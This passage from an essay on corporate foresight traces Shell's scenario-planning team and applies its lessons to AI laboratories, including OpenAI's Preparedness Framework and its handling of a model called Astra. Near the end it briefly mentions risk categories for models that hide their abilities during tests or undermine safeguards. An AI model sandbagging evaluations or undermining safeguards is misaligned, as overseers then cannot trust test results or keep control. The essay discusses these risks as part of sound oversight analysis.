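The oil prices in Shell's written scenarios were lower than those in the popular account. According to Jefferson, Shell's planners could not imagine in January 1971 that oil would exceed $2.75 a barrel by 1975. The highest price in the January 1973 booklet was $6.15. Yet *The man who saw the future*, journalist Art Kleiner's 2003 profile of Wack in strategy+business, says that the planners' message before the crisis included prices of up to $10, and that the price reached $13 by 1975. Higher figures seem to have circulated outside the booklets. Jefferson recalls that, before joining Shell, he gave its chairman, David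 Barran, a guess of $10–12. A British government study of May 1973 also had a crisis case of $9, which Turnbull considers similar to Barran's earlier warnings.

Shell was not alone in seeing the danger. BP had studied the risk of a supply squeeze by 1967, and it also warned the British government in 1971. Kleiner writes that everybody in the industry knew change was coming but nobody was prepared to act. After their interviews, Wilkinson and Kupers have "no solid examples" of Shell foreseeing developments better than other companies. In its anniversary book, Shell (2013) claims that its decision-makers were mentally prepared, which is more modest than claiming to have predicted events, and harder to check.

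### Which decisions changed

After the September 1972 presentation, top management extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger national companies. It also decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. So the team already had a place in Shell's planning procedure a year before the embargo made it famous.

Although the scenarios had a place in the procedure, Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them before the crisis. He credits the 1973 work with helping Shell to decentralise further, so that each national company could respond to its own market. That claim rests mainly on his own account, and Shell was already less centralised than its rivals.

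There is better evidence that the team influenced Shell's diversification. Davidson later recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. One of these was the 1973 purchase of half of a nuclear business owned by Gulf Oil. It was among the largest decisions clearly linked to the early scenarios, and it was a costly mistake. Shell concluded that it could not build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought back the share in 1981.

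The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that Wack's scenarios changed Shell's operations much and treats them more as a product of business education. Turnbull partly agrees. He thinks Wack's reputation owes a good deal to self-promotion and to the publicity skills of Kleiner and Napier Collyns, another member of the team. But he concludes from Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company, and British archives show their effect on energy policy.

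Less famous decisions may have mattered more to Shell's finances. Jefferson recalls that the team strongly influenced refining and chemicals, mainly by tempering unfounded optimism about heavy investment. In 1981, for example, he used a scenario called Hard Times to argue successfully against expanding Shell's refineries in Europe. Wilkinson and Kupers similarly think that scenarios for a particular project or country improved decisions directly, while global scenarios did so only indirectly.

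### From seventh to second

The management training site Mind Tools gives a popular, more impressive version of the story, in which Shell rose from the seventh most profitable oil company to the second within a year because of the team's preparations.

The ranking has no clear origin. Mind Tools cites no source for it, and the claim does not appear in Wack, Jefferson, or Wilkinson and Kupers, who all had reason to mention such a success. The closest match is in strategy+business, where Kleiner writes that *Forbes* called Shell the "Ugly Sister" for its weak finances in the late 1960s, and that Shell later became one of the industry's two leaders, with Exxon. A later writer may have turned the ugly sister into the seventh because the major oil companies were called the "Seven Sisters", but this is only a guess.

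The timing also makes the claim doubtful. Wack says a new oil facility takes about five years to bring into service. The managers who heard the September 1972 presentation had 13 months before the embargo, enough to postpone some orders but not to rebuild the company. Oil companies in general made very large profits after the price rise, so a one-year ranking would depend heavily on which companies had cheap oil in stock and which kept access to crude. If the ranking refers to size, it is even less plausible, because Shell already produced 10% of the world's oil and gas before the crises.

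The scenarios may also have helped Shell over a longer period. Kleiner thinks the habits of thrift Shell adopted in 1972 and 1973 also helped it through the second price shock, in 1979. But he offers no comparison that separates the effect of the scenarios from that of Shell's other advantages.

### Later heads and a neglected decade

Wack and Newland both left in 1982, so the team lost its two founders nine years after its early result. Jefferson thinks its judgement had already slipped. Both men were attached to an optimistic scenario, A New Belle Epoque, about which most of the team had doubts. In March 1976 Jefferson had a hunch that opponents of the Shah of Iran would overthrow him, and only one colleague on the team agreed. The possibility of a coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia reached a scenario booklet in June 1978, as a political "accident". Jefferson also says that Wack and Newland prepared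 too late for the fall in oil prices that followed. Kleiner gives them more credit, since Newland stood before the managing directors in 1982 and recited "Humpty Dumpty" to describe the coming collapse of the producers' cartel. (Jefferson's memories, like Wack's, tend to show their owner in a good light.)

Top management largely ignored the global scenarios of the 1980s. Veterans gave Wilkinson and Kupers several reasons, including that planners did not listen to executives' concerns and wrote too much about the world and too little about Shell. Andersson found a deeper disagreement in the archives. The planners had concluded that the age of cheap fossil fuels was over and that the industry had not coped well with the crises, conclusions that few oil executives wanted to hear. Shell's team then still had its name and task but little access to decisions, which made it closer to Laboratory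 B in the Horizon example.

| Years | Heads | Top management | Standing of the team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971–1981 | Wack, Newland | committee of managing directors | modest, then high after 1973 |
| Early to mid-1980s | Peter Schwartz for part of the time | committee of managing directors | largely ignored |
| 1988 into the 1990s | Kees van der Heijden, then Joseph Jaworski | committee of managing directors | improved; public scenarios from 1992 |
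| 1999–2003 | Ged Davis | committee of managing directors | famous, with doubts among veterans |
| 2006 to at least 2022 | Jeremy Bentham | chief executive, after the 2005 restructuring | more focused on energy and more public |

Van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, began by interviewing Shell's leaders at length to find out what worried them. His successor, Jaworski, spent his first six months on more than 100 such interviews, each lasting three or four hours. The team also wrote fewer scenarios. Some early sets had six or seven. By the mid-1970s it often wrote three, but managers tended to pick the middle one as a forecast. From 1989 it usually wrote two.

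In 1992 Shell began publishing shortened versions of its global scenarios, after keeping them private long enough to gain an advantage. It still had expensive surprises. Kleiner thinks the scenarios might have helped Shell avoid the damage from its 1995 plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage facility in the North Sea. When the team celebrated its 30th anniversary in 2002, Collyns complained that in scenario planning more widely, workshops of three or four days had replaced years of research.

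In 2005, Shell replaced its two parent companies and its committee with a more conventional structure under a chief executive. The team's head became a vice-president for the "global business environment", a title Davis had already held in 2002. The team stopped producing scenarios on a regular schedule and wrote them when it saw a need. It also built a large computer model of world energy, which helped it present recession scenarios to Shell's executive committee within days of Lehman Brothers' collapse in 2008. Wilkinson and Kupers's history gives no figures for staff or budget, so it does not show how the team's size changed.

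The purpose changed too. Wack and Newland had avoided writing about the future they wanted, but in 2018 the team published Sky, a scenario built to show how the world could meet the climate goals of the Paris Agreement. Bentham told Jefferson in 2021 that ideas from the team's 2016 work on net-zero emissions had become core parts of Shell's strategy. Shell made a similar claim for its 2008 scenarios in the foreword to *Signals & Signposts*. One of those scenarios had renewable energy growing rapidly, yet *The Guardian* reported in 2009 that Shell was dropping wind, solar and hydropower in favour of biofuels. A scenario isn't a plan, so the two are consistent, but they show how little a published scenario reveals about the company's next investment.

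Shell still promotes the scenarios on its website, with praise from outsiders such as the economist Tim Harford. This shows that Shell still values the scenarios' name in public, but not what staff, money or access to decisions the team had in 2025 or 2026.

### The explanations of Wilkinson and Kupers

Wilkinson and Kupers identify seven principles that they believe define Shell's approach and help explain why it has lasted. They studied only Shell, so they cannot show that teams without these principles closed. Wack mentions in passing that planners at many companies abandoned scenarios when their managers asked what to do with them, but he doesn't say how those planners worked.

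The first principle is that scenarios should be plausible, with no claim that they are probable. The team held this view from the beginning, so the principle cannot explain why executives valued the work in 1974 and ignored it in 1984. It may explain why the team survived bad misses, because a team that offers several scenarios without probabilities is hard to prove wrong, which protects its reputation.

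Relevance to executives' concerns is a better candidate, because it changed over time. Executives ignored the scenarios when the planners neglected their concerns, and paid more attention after the 1988 interviews. But the team also cut its scenarios to two in 1989, and world events were changing quickly, so either could also explain the recovery. And while relevance may explain the team's influence, it doesn't explain how the team survived the years in the 1980s when executives found its work irrelevant.

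Memorable stories and supporting numbers probably helped the team hold an audience of engineers. But they don't explain why the team was in danger in some years and not others, because it used striking names and some computer models almost throughout. One model from 1974 had over 3,000 equations and took nearly 20 hours to run. The later energy model helped after Lehman's collapse, but it did not fit the American shale gas boom or Germany's faster move to renewables after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Wilkinson and Kupers themselves warn that relying on the model could weaken what makes scenarios useful.

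Wilkinson and Kupers also credit the team with helping managers to disagree safely. A manager could discuss a story about expensive oil without opposing a colleague's budget. This suited Shell, whose top committee worked by consensus. When Shell introduced a chief executive in 2005, the team had to find a new use, and Wilkinson and Kupers say it helped to manage disagreement over strategy in a more centralised company. Their explanation is hard to test because it fits both arrangements equally well.

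Another of their principles is that scenarios should belong to a wider system of strategic management. Formal links of this kind can prolong a unit's life, but Wack himself worried about corporate planning that had become a "rain dance", an annual ritual with no effect on the weather. Such a ritual can survive for decades because it is scheduled every year, in which case its survival is not evidence that it influences decisions.

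The remaining explanation is that scenarios were useful outside the company. Wilkinson and Kupers report long periods in which Shell's leaders struggled to see the value of the work, but they found that everyone apparently came to agree that it helped Shell deal with outsiders. Planners wrote scenarios with state oil companies in Brunei, Kuwait, Nigeria and Oman, and a year of joint work with the Chinese government gave Shell insights it could not have gained in negotiations. Shell benefited from this work whether or not its own executives followed the scenarios, so the work could have sustained the team through the years of neglect. The public scenarios began in 1992, too late to have had this effect, but private work with outsiders began in the early 1970s.

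### Other reasons to keep the team

Oil companies make unusually long investments. Shell needed 15 years to write off a new facility, which matched the delay in one of the 1973 phantom scenarios. When investments last this long, a foresight unit can pay for itself even if managers rarely follow its advice. Suppose a team costs $5 million a year and once in 30 years stops the company from building a refinery that would have lost $250 million. The team has cost $150 million and saved $250 million. Jefferson's account of how the planners reduced enthusiasm for refineries makes this pattern plausible, although he gives no figures.

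Long investments create a need for foresight, but they do not explain why Shell in particular met it with a scenario team. Its rivals built refineries too, and Wack describes a well-respected oil company that was still relying on a badly mistaken forecast of demand in 1978. Shell also closed its Unified Planning Machinery while it had the same long commitments. At AI laboratories, long investments are likely to create less support for a foresight unit where the main decisions concern models that rivals will overtake within a year.

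Shell's collegial top management may have helped more. Until 2005 the company had no chief executive who could abolish the team, and its managing directors looked for consensus before they sent proposals to the boards of the parent companies. Several of them had sponsored the team at the start, according to strategy+business, so it still had protectors when one sponsor left. In the mid-1980s the chairman, Lo van Wachem, also told the team to study how concern for sustainability would affect the energy business, although top management largely ignored the global scenarios that decade.

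A committee can protect a unit out of indecision as well as conviction. Either way, management by committee cannot be essential at every stage, because the team continued under chief executives for at least 17 years after 2005. Bentham served under at least three of them. The committee may have mattered most while the team was young or out of favour.

The team's reputation may also explain why it survived. The Shell story spread through Wack's 1985 articles and through former planners such as Schwartz and Collyns, who co-founded a consulting firm, the Global Business Network. An American government report of the early 2000s found that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process. Closing a team with that reputation would have been embarrassing, and an executive might have kept it just to avoid having to explain the closure. When EarthSky asked how scenarios help, decades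 after the crisis, a later head of the team still cited the 1970s.

Reputation cannot fully explain the team's survival, because much of its fame came after the first years of neglect and was partly a result of surviving. If Shell had closed the team in 1983, Wack's articles would have described an abandoned experiment, and fewer companies would have copied it. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) could describe several generations of planners refining the method only because the team had lasted that long.

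The historians' explanation is political. In the early 1970s, Shell faced producing countries that wanted control of their oil, Western governments that might regulate or nationalise oil companies, and a public debate about limits to growth. Andersson argues that Shell used scenarios to answer these threats with attractive pictures of a future built on markets and innovation. The scenarios also helped Shell look for conflicting interests among the producers and for new oil in Africa. By 1979 the planners were studying how involving people early could calm local opposition to large industrial projects.

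Turnbull traces one such effort. In the autumn of 1971, Barran warned the British prime minister, Edward Heath, of an energy crisis. Heath's policy staff included former and seconded Shell employees, and its head, Victor Rothschild, had been Shell's research director. The staff's 1973 report used three oil-price scenarios, called Easy, Scarce and Crisis. Shell also encouraged governments to save energy, because its planners reasoned that countries less dependent on oil would be harder for the producers to pressure and would have less reason to take over the industry themselves. The British trade ministry still expected prices to fall, so Shell's access did not determine government policy.

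This explanation fits the neglected decade better than most, since a team that gives a company access to governments is worth keeping even when the company ignores its advice. Both critical and admiring accounts also support it. Andersson is critical of Shell and considers the official company history, written by historians Shell paid, too kind to the scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers admire the team, but they describe the same outside uses in friendlier words. When Jefferson and a colleague brought the latest scenarios to the US energy agency in Washington in March 1975, staff first put them in a small office without curtains. About four hours later, nearly 250 people had gathered to listen.

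But most of the evidence for a political purpose comes from planners' papers, and planners had reason to stress uses that would please their managers. This evidence shows what Shell did with the scenarios more clearly than why it kept paying for them. The best evidence would come from the occasions when Shell nearly closed the team, but Wilkinson and Kupers give neither the dates nor the arguments that saved it.

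## How foresight is tied to decisions

Shell's executives were free to ignore their planners' scenarios, and at times they did. A foresight unit is harder to ignore if the organisation has agreed beforehand how it will respond to a finding. Under such an agreement, an executive is responsible for a question, the unit analyses it, the executive and the unit agree on a trigger, a named person must respond when the trigger occurs, and someone records the response.

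Suppose a laboratory sells a model that can make phone calls, and the head of product must decide whether customers may use it without proving who they are. The chain might look like this:

| Link | In the example | How it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Should customers have to prove their identity? | Nobody with the power to decide has asked |
| Analysis | The unit studies how fraudsters would use the calls | It arrives too late, or managers cannot use it |
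| Trigger | The next model fools more than 20% of volunteers in a test | Nobody agreed what result would be enough |
| Named person | The head of product must respond within 14 days | Everyone expects someone else to act |
| Record | The checks introduced, or the reason for refusing them | Nobody can tell a refusal from an oversight |

A warning changes the decision only if all five links hold. If each holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. If the trigger holds only 20% of the time and the other four links hold 90%, all five hold 13% of the time. Perfect analysis would raise that to 15%, but a trigger that held half the time would raise it to 33%. Foresight staff tend to work on the analysis because it is the link they control, even when another link is weaker.

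### Whose question it is

*How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) describes a large American city's water utility whose planners wrote scenarios about future supply and demand. Most operational managers did not know what to do with them. Ten years later, when the utility considered another exercise to support its carbon-neutrality goal, few people wanted to take part. The paper also describes an American transport company whose managers had lively discussions about electric trucks but were reluctant to show their scenarios to top executives. A senior engineer explained that they were trained to argue from data, and the scenarios might look like fiction.

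One remedy is to start from what the executives already believe. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues call these beliefs the "ghost scenario", the future that a company's current strategy takes for granted. The Finnish food company Fazer first asked what it would do if sales volumes or margins fell sharply, but these questions were about Fazer itself and did little to broaden its thinking. Its strategy team then interviewed senior managers, listed 15 assumptions they shared, and agreed with the management team to focus on three or four. One resulting scenario described a climate that damaged the crops Fazer buys. Managers had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions, and the scenario made them consider what would happen if those efforts failed.

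The British insurer Unum Limited used the same method. It began in January 2025 and presented its scenarios to the executive team in March, because the board expected a draft strategy in May. The scenarios tested assumptions about whether AI would displace workers and how far the government would intervene in the labour market. Both matter to a company that sells insurance through employers. Language models helped with the research and writing, and Ramirez and colleagues estimate that the models cut the time to produce the scenario narratives and videos by 40% at Unum and 50% at Fazer.

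Faster analysis helps when it delivers a finding before the decision is made, as at Unum, but it doesn't help with the steps that follow. Fazer concluded that people put scenarios aside too easily unless the company builds them into its existing strategy reviews, so it required each business to say how it would deal with the scenarios. The evidence from both companies comes from sympathetic sources, since a manager from each is a co-author, and it describes better discussions more than changed decisions.

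Other leaders may not accept a question as theirs just because the top executive asked it. In 2005 a new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of commercial and foreign spaceflight. At a retreat in 2006 the centre's leaders rejected them and wrote their own, which assumed that the centre would keep its dominant role. According to a study by González and Heracleous, summarised in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), the rejected ideas still led to industry partnerships and a new post of chief technologist. However, the study's leader had spent more than three decades at NASA, and the growth of commercial spaceflight might have pushed the centre in the same direction without any scenarios.

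### Foresight that ends at the presentation

At a large Swedish automotive company, the central strategy team sits directly below executive management. Every year it leads a foresight project that looks 20 to 40 years ahead. Colleagues from across the company investigate politics, technology and other areas, compare their findings in workshops and develop scenarios. The project's leader then presents the scenarios to the board and to the leaders of each division. Westlund and Furubom (2025), in *Corporate Foresight in a Global Enterprise*, found that the process ends with these presentations.

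A member of the team said it aimed to "inform and inspire". Nobody has to respond, and the project's leader wondered whether the audience used the material or carried on as before. A strategy manager from one division, who had contributed to the work, did not know what had happened to it. A colleague in the same division said that an hour-long presentation contained too much to apply to their own business and would have preferred a discussion.

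The divisions also plan over shorter periods than the central team. One sets strategy in five-year cycles, and its former finance chief considered anything that did not pay off within three to five years speculation. A scenario for 2050 does not require such a manager to do anything this year. The central team could make it relevant sooner by identifying a decision within the five-year plan that would be expensive to reverse later.

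Westlund and Furubom's master's thesis covers a single anonymous company, so it cannot show how common this is. *Translating foresight insights into action* (Kemppainen, 2026) found milder versions of the problem in four large Finnish companies. The interviewees, five company representatives and two outside experts, all said turning findings into action was the hardest phase. One company prepared options for each scenario in advance, with probabilities and estimated financial effects. Another made foresight an explicit part of its strategy function, with a clear owner, and Kemppainen rated its foresight the most developed of the four. Because she interviewed only one or two people at each company, that rating depends heavily on how well each person described their own work.

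A third Finnish company wanted proof before it acted, so it tested ideas itself or looked for evidence that others had already responded successfully to the same change. Testing can preserve the advantage of an early warning, but a company that waits for others to succeed loses most of that advantage.

Companies can even publish their scenarios without using them. Chermack and colleagues also summarise a study by Wade and colleagues of climate reports from 24 major Australian companies. Many of the companies treated scenarios as "box-ticking", and only some described concrete changes to investments, business models or risk management. Public reports may leave out confidential decisions, so the study probably understates the scenarios' influence somewhat.

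### Triggers and monitoring

A member of the Swedish company's strategy team said it should decide on a long-term finding once it understood enough to move with confidence, but nobody had defined "enough". The same person had good reason to be cautious, since a company that had invested in hydrogen a year earlier would have entered a booming market in which firms were now going bankrupt.

An organisation can define "enough" by working out when a response becomes worth its cost. If a safeguard costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L, it pays for itself when the probability p of that loss satisfies:

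p > C / (r × L)

A $2 million safeguard that halves the risk of a $50 million loss is worth building if the risk exceeds 2 / (0.5 × 50), or 8%. The unit and the executive may disagree about whether the present risk is 4% or 12%, but they can agree on the 8% threshold before the next test result. Agreement is harder after the result arrives, because the executive then has to protect a launch date while the unit defends its warning.

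A trigger is more useful when the organisation has kept a cheap way to respond. Schoemaker and Phadnis call this an adaptive strategy. For example, a laboratory could spend $100 million on all the computing power it might need, which would be worth $180 million if demand is high and $40 million if it is low. Or it could buy half now for $55 million and the rest for another $55 million if demand turns out to be high. If demand is low, the first half alone would be worth $35 million, so the laboratory would lose $20 million instead of $60 million.

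| | High demand | Low demand | Average at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy everything now | +$80 million | −$60 million | +$10 million |
| Buy in two stages | +$70 million | −$20 million | +$25 million |

A planner who assumes high demand will buy everything at once. With these figures, that is the better choice only if the chance of high demand is above 80%. Staging the purchase creates a later decision, with the sales figures on an agreed date as the obvious trigger. Schoemaker and Phadnis similarly report that senior transport experts had strongly favoured building large freight projects immediately, but moved towards building in stages after working through four scenarios.

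Someone must then watch for the trigger. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces with goods other than weapons, set up what Schoemaker and Phadnis call a strategic radar. Each quarter, 15 experts rated the relevance of about 100 signals, roughly 20 in each of five categories, and then debated the 20 to 30 most relevant with managers. The radar showed that businesses were adopting radio identification tags more slowly than expected, and the agency adjusted its logistics strategy sooner than it otherwise would have.

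Schoemaker and Phadnis want organisations to combine scenarios with five other practices: adaptive strategies, monitoring, organisational agility, skilled decision-making and strong leadership. Their most complete example is a chemical producer they call Alchemy, which tested its Asia-Pacific supply chain strategy against four scenarios in about 2011. The work involved the supply chain leaders of 18 business units and covered 13 countries. By mid-2014, initiatives that suited most scenarios were advancing smoothly, while Alchemy was suspending those that suited only one.

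That pattern shows that the scenarios stayed connected to the company's projects for three years, which is more than most case studies can show. Alchemy's managers had decided at the outset to give priority to projects that worked in several scenarios, so the pattern doesn't show that the company chose better projects.

The evidence for the five practices as a set is weaker. The authors know their cases at first hand, but some of the companies are unnamed and there are no comparison companies. Schoemaker has also founded a scenario-planning firm. The authors attribute failed exercises to a lack of "connective tissue" in the organisation, but they offer no way to measure it before the outcome is known. They also claim that Shell ignored its first scenarios, whereas in Wack's account some parts of the company acted on them before the crisis. The advice to tie scenarios to other processes is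 plausible and fits Fazer's experience, but nobody has tested whether all five practices are necessary.

### When managers see no way out

Published cases are more often successes than failures. In *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) warned that the lack of documented failures could mislead organisations into using scenario methods where they do not work. They then described a failure of their own, at a large company whose main product faced replacement by new technology. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, by Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, retells the case under the name Beta Co. and compares it with a success.

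Before the exercise, the researchers interviewed the nine members of Beta's senior management team. One said the company would not exist in ten years if it went on as it was. Another said it was crucial to diversify immediately, but also that the business would probably still be fine in ten years if it didn't. A third feared that new technology would kill the main product but took comfort from the industry's slow pace of change. Several doubted the company had the skills to enter other markets.

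The scenarios made the managers' position worse. In them, the new technology was certain to arrive, and none of the team's strategies would work across the range of futures described. The company could only continue as before, so Hodgkinson and Wright judged the exercise a failure.

The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann developed a theory of how people make decisions under stress. In their theory, people calmly stay on their present course if they see no serious risk in it, and calmly change course if they see a serious risk and a safe alternative. When every option looks dangerous, people who believe a better one exists search for it carefully if they think they have enough time, and in a panic if they think time is short. Those who have given up hope of finding a better option protect themselves from the stress by postponing the decision, passing it to someone else or exaggerating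 the merits of what they already do.

Hodgkinson and Wright found all three defences at Beta. They argue that these defences were the main reason the exercise failed, and that the chief executive set off unconscious processes in the group that strengthened them. On this account, a more vivid warning would only have increased the stress.

The successful case is a Scottish whisky bottler, CBC Co. Its managers initially wanted to bottle 25% more whisky. During the workshops they realised that the company was carrying risks for everyone else. It paid for large stocks of bottles and labels, and it kept changing its production schedule because customers ordered at short notice. The managers had thought of this flexibility as a strength, but it was costing them money. They took a proposal to the board of the parent group, and 18 months later the director of whisky operations said that CBC had gone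 from an independent bottler to managing the supply chain for the whole group.

Wright and colleagues interviewed both teams beforehand, using the same questions. They think the decisive difference was that CBC's managers clearly believed they could find a better strategy, while Beta's didn't. They conclude that such interviews can help show in advance whether a team will be receptive to scenarios.

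Two companies are too few to establish this. The researchers sorted CBC's answers into the categories of a theory they already favoured, and they acknowledge that their reading is subjective, although they printed all 84 statements they used. Beta may also have had no good options, in which case the exercise gave an accurate answer and the result needs no psychological explanation. The researchers classified a manager's remark that "the board faces a key decision, not us" as a defence, passing the buck, but it looks more like a fact about the company, since a change of direction on that scale may well have been the board's to make. CBC's team also needed a board decision, and it went to the board with a proposal.

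Either reading gives a foresight unit a reason to ask, before it starts, what else the managers could afford to do if the current plan fails under the scenarios, and who could approve it. A unit that warns of a danger should bring at least one response that the manager it is briefing can choose, as the Finnish company did when it prepared options for each scenario. If no such response exists, the unit should take the finding to someone with more authority or money.

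### Tools that managers come to need

Foresight staff cannot attend every decision, but they can build forms and models for decision-makers to use in their absence. In *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014), Hall, Mikes and Millo followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. Earlier accounting research had explained such experts' influence mainly by their place in the organisation and their personal connections. Hall, Mikes and Millo added what they call toolmaking: how experts adopt, use and rework tools as they deal with managers.

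Mikes, Hall and Millo call the banks Saxon and Anglo in *How experts gain influence*, an article for managers. The two risk groups had the same influence in theory, they write, but in practice Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's was little noticed outside its own specialities. Saxon's risk managers were strong in four skills, and Anglo's in only some of them. The skills were toolmaking, trailblazing (finding new uses for their expertise), teamwork, and translating technical material into terms that decision-makers understood.

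For a laboratory, the tool might be a one-page form that every release manager completes. The manager records which capability threshold the next model is closest to, when the unit expects a model to reach it, and how many months the safeguard will take to build. If a model is expected to reach the threshold before the safeguard is ready, the manager can see the problem without reading a scenario. When managers complain that a question is unclear, the unit changes the form and learns something about their work.

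The banks' experience fits the idea that risk groups gain influence by making useful tools, but the causation may also run the other way, because managers are more willing to try a form from a group they already trust. A study of only two banks can't separate these explanations. An influential risk group also isn't necessarily correct. A form can stay in use after the people who understood it have left. If the unit closes, release managers may keep copying last year's forecast into the form without anyone making a new one.

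### The Preparedness Framework as a decision rule

OpenAI has written most of the chain into its Preparedness Framework for safety. The April 2025 version works in six steps.

1. OpenAI chooses the risk categories. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new in comparison with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
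2. Each category has two capability thresholds. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model at the Critical level could open routes that did not exist before.
3. Staff evaluate the model with automated tests that they can repeat often, and with slower investigations by experts where needed.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from several parts of the company, reviews the results. It judges whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it makes a recommendation.
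5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. The board of directors can review the decision and reverse it.
6. The level determines the safeguards. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI undertook to halt further development at that level until it had specified safeguards that would be good enough.

This rule fills several gaps in the Swedish company's approach. Someone is responsible for deciding whether the laboratory may continue developing a particular model or release it. The laboratory sets the thresholds before it has the results, and it records the results and safeguards in written reports.

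The rule still leaves room for judgement. It sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient" safeguards, and the executive who receives the advisory group's recommendation can reject it. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly discloses the change and meets other conditions. The company can also rewrite the whole framework, except where the law restricts this.

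### How the rule worked for Astra

OpenAI applied the rule to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers would get the full abilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

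OpenAI thus restricted work 25 days before it reached its conclusion. Restricting work when a capability cannot be ruled out is much more cautious than waiting until it has been shown. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts to break into a well-defended test system. Its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, has an over 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If the laboratory waits for a clear success in its own tests, it may by then have given many people access to the model.

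A laboratory that applied the cautious trigger to every risk would restrict harmless models too, because tests can rarely rule out a dangerous ability completely. The laboratory needs to state how much uncertainty it will accept, for instance by requiring a certain number of failed attempts to elicit the ability with the best available tools.

The restricted release also shows that a company has options between releasing everything and releasing nothing when a model reaches a threshold. Executives are more likely to listen to a foresight unit if they can respond by limiting who may use one ability, because the company then keeps most of its sales.

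The case is weaker evidence about the value of foresight staff. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the model, chose the response and supplied most of the public account. That account does not show whether an earlier forecast gave the company more time to prepare, or whether the tests alone would have led to the same restrictions. The pause covered only work that fell short of the new controls. Whether that met the April 2025 promise to halt development depends on whether OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by the time of the pause and whether the promise's wording still applied. Axios reported in August that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI made the decision after disputed reports that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, so the company was still applying its thresholds in some form, whoever did the work.

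### Risks that have no threshold

A foresight unit that serves such a rule knows what its readers need, but this can narrow its work. Executives expect the cyber result and credit the unit for delivering it, but they don't expect a memo about a danger that no category covers. The unit may therefore stop writing such memos, especially when it has few staff. The Swedish strategy team made a similar choice, although it had no thresholds. One member thought a neighbouring industry might produce a major competitor, but the team left that industry out of the project because studying it would take too much time.

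The framework's criteria leave out some harms, such as people gradually losing the ability to check a model's work, because they are neither sudden nor easy to measure. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk category, but the April 2025 version dropped it and left it to the company's other rules. The April 2025 version also lists research categories, including models that hide their abilities during tests or undermine safeguards. OpenAI studies these risks, but they have no thresholds that automatically require a response. The company may have good reasons, since a badly chosen threshold can trigger an expensive response when there is no danger. But a harm could become serious while experts still disagree about how to measure it.

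Schoemaker and Phadnis argue that the most valuable signals in monitoring are sometimes those that fit none of the scenarios, because they suggest that the scenarios are wrong. Shell, like many other organisations, did not anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. A unit that records only the signals on its list cannot notice that the list is out of date.

Adding a second, slower process for deciding whether the laboratory needs a new threshold would be better than removing the existing thresholds, which would return the unit to only informing and inspiring. The unit could reserve part of its time for risks outside the framework and put forward those that look serious. A named executive would have to adopt, test or reject each proposal within, say, 60 days and give a written reason.

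The time this search takes is fairly predictable. Suppose staff examine 40 possible risks a year, spend a week on each and find one that deserves a threshold. That takes most of one person's year, or a little under a tenth of a ten-person unit's time. A reviewer who counts only adopted proposals will see the work on the other 39 as waste, so the mandate should explicitly protect that time. It also matters who receives the proposals, because a new threshold can delay launches, and a head of product whose bonus depends on those launches has a reason to find the evidence too thin.

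## Reporting lines, budgets and independence

A head of product whose bonus depends on launches has as much reason to resist the foresight unit itself as to resist one of its proposals. This matters more if that executive hears the unit's findings first, controls its budget or can stop its reports from going further.

A laboratory can set up a central unit that reports to the chief executive or the board. It can put the unit inside a larger department, usually research or strategy. Or it can rely on embedded staff instead of a separate unit.

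| Arrangement | What the specialists learn | Who can cut them | Who can overrule them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central unit under the chief executive | Plans from every department, often late and in summary | Chief executive | Chief executive, possibly without the board's knowledge |
| Central unit under the board | Board papers, and whatever the unit has a right to demand | Board | Board |
| Unit inside research or strategy | That department's plans in detail, less about the others | Head of the department | Head of the department, before top executives see the finding |
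| Embedded staff | Daily work, including ideas that are not yet in any plan | Each team's manager, one post at a time | Each team's manager |

Embedded staff can disappear without anyone deciding to reduce foresight, whereas abolishing a central unit takes a single decision that everybody notices. Suppose one specialist works in each of ten teams, and each manager has a 20% chance every year of permanently moving their specialist to other work. After three years, about five specialists remain (10 × 0.8³).

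The Swedish automotive company's case suggests that a high position in the organisation doesn't guarantee influence further down. A unit that reports to the board has another difficulty, because directors meet only a few times a year and get most of their information from the managers whose plans the unit may criticise.

### Why put the specialists inside the teams

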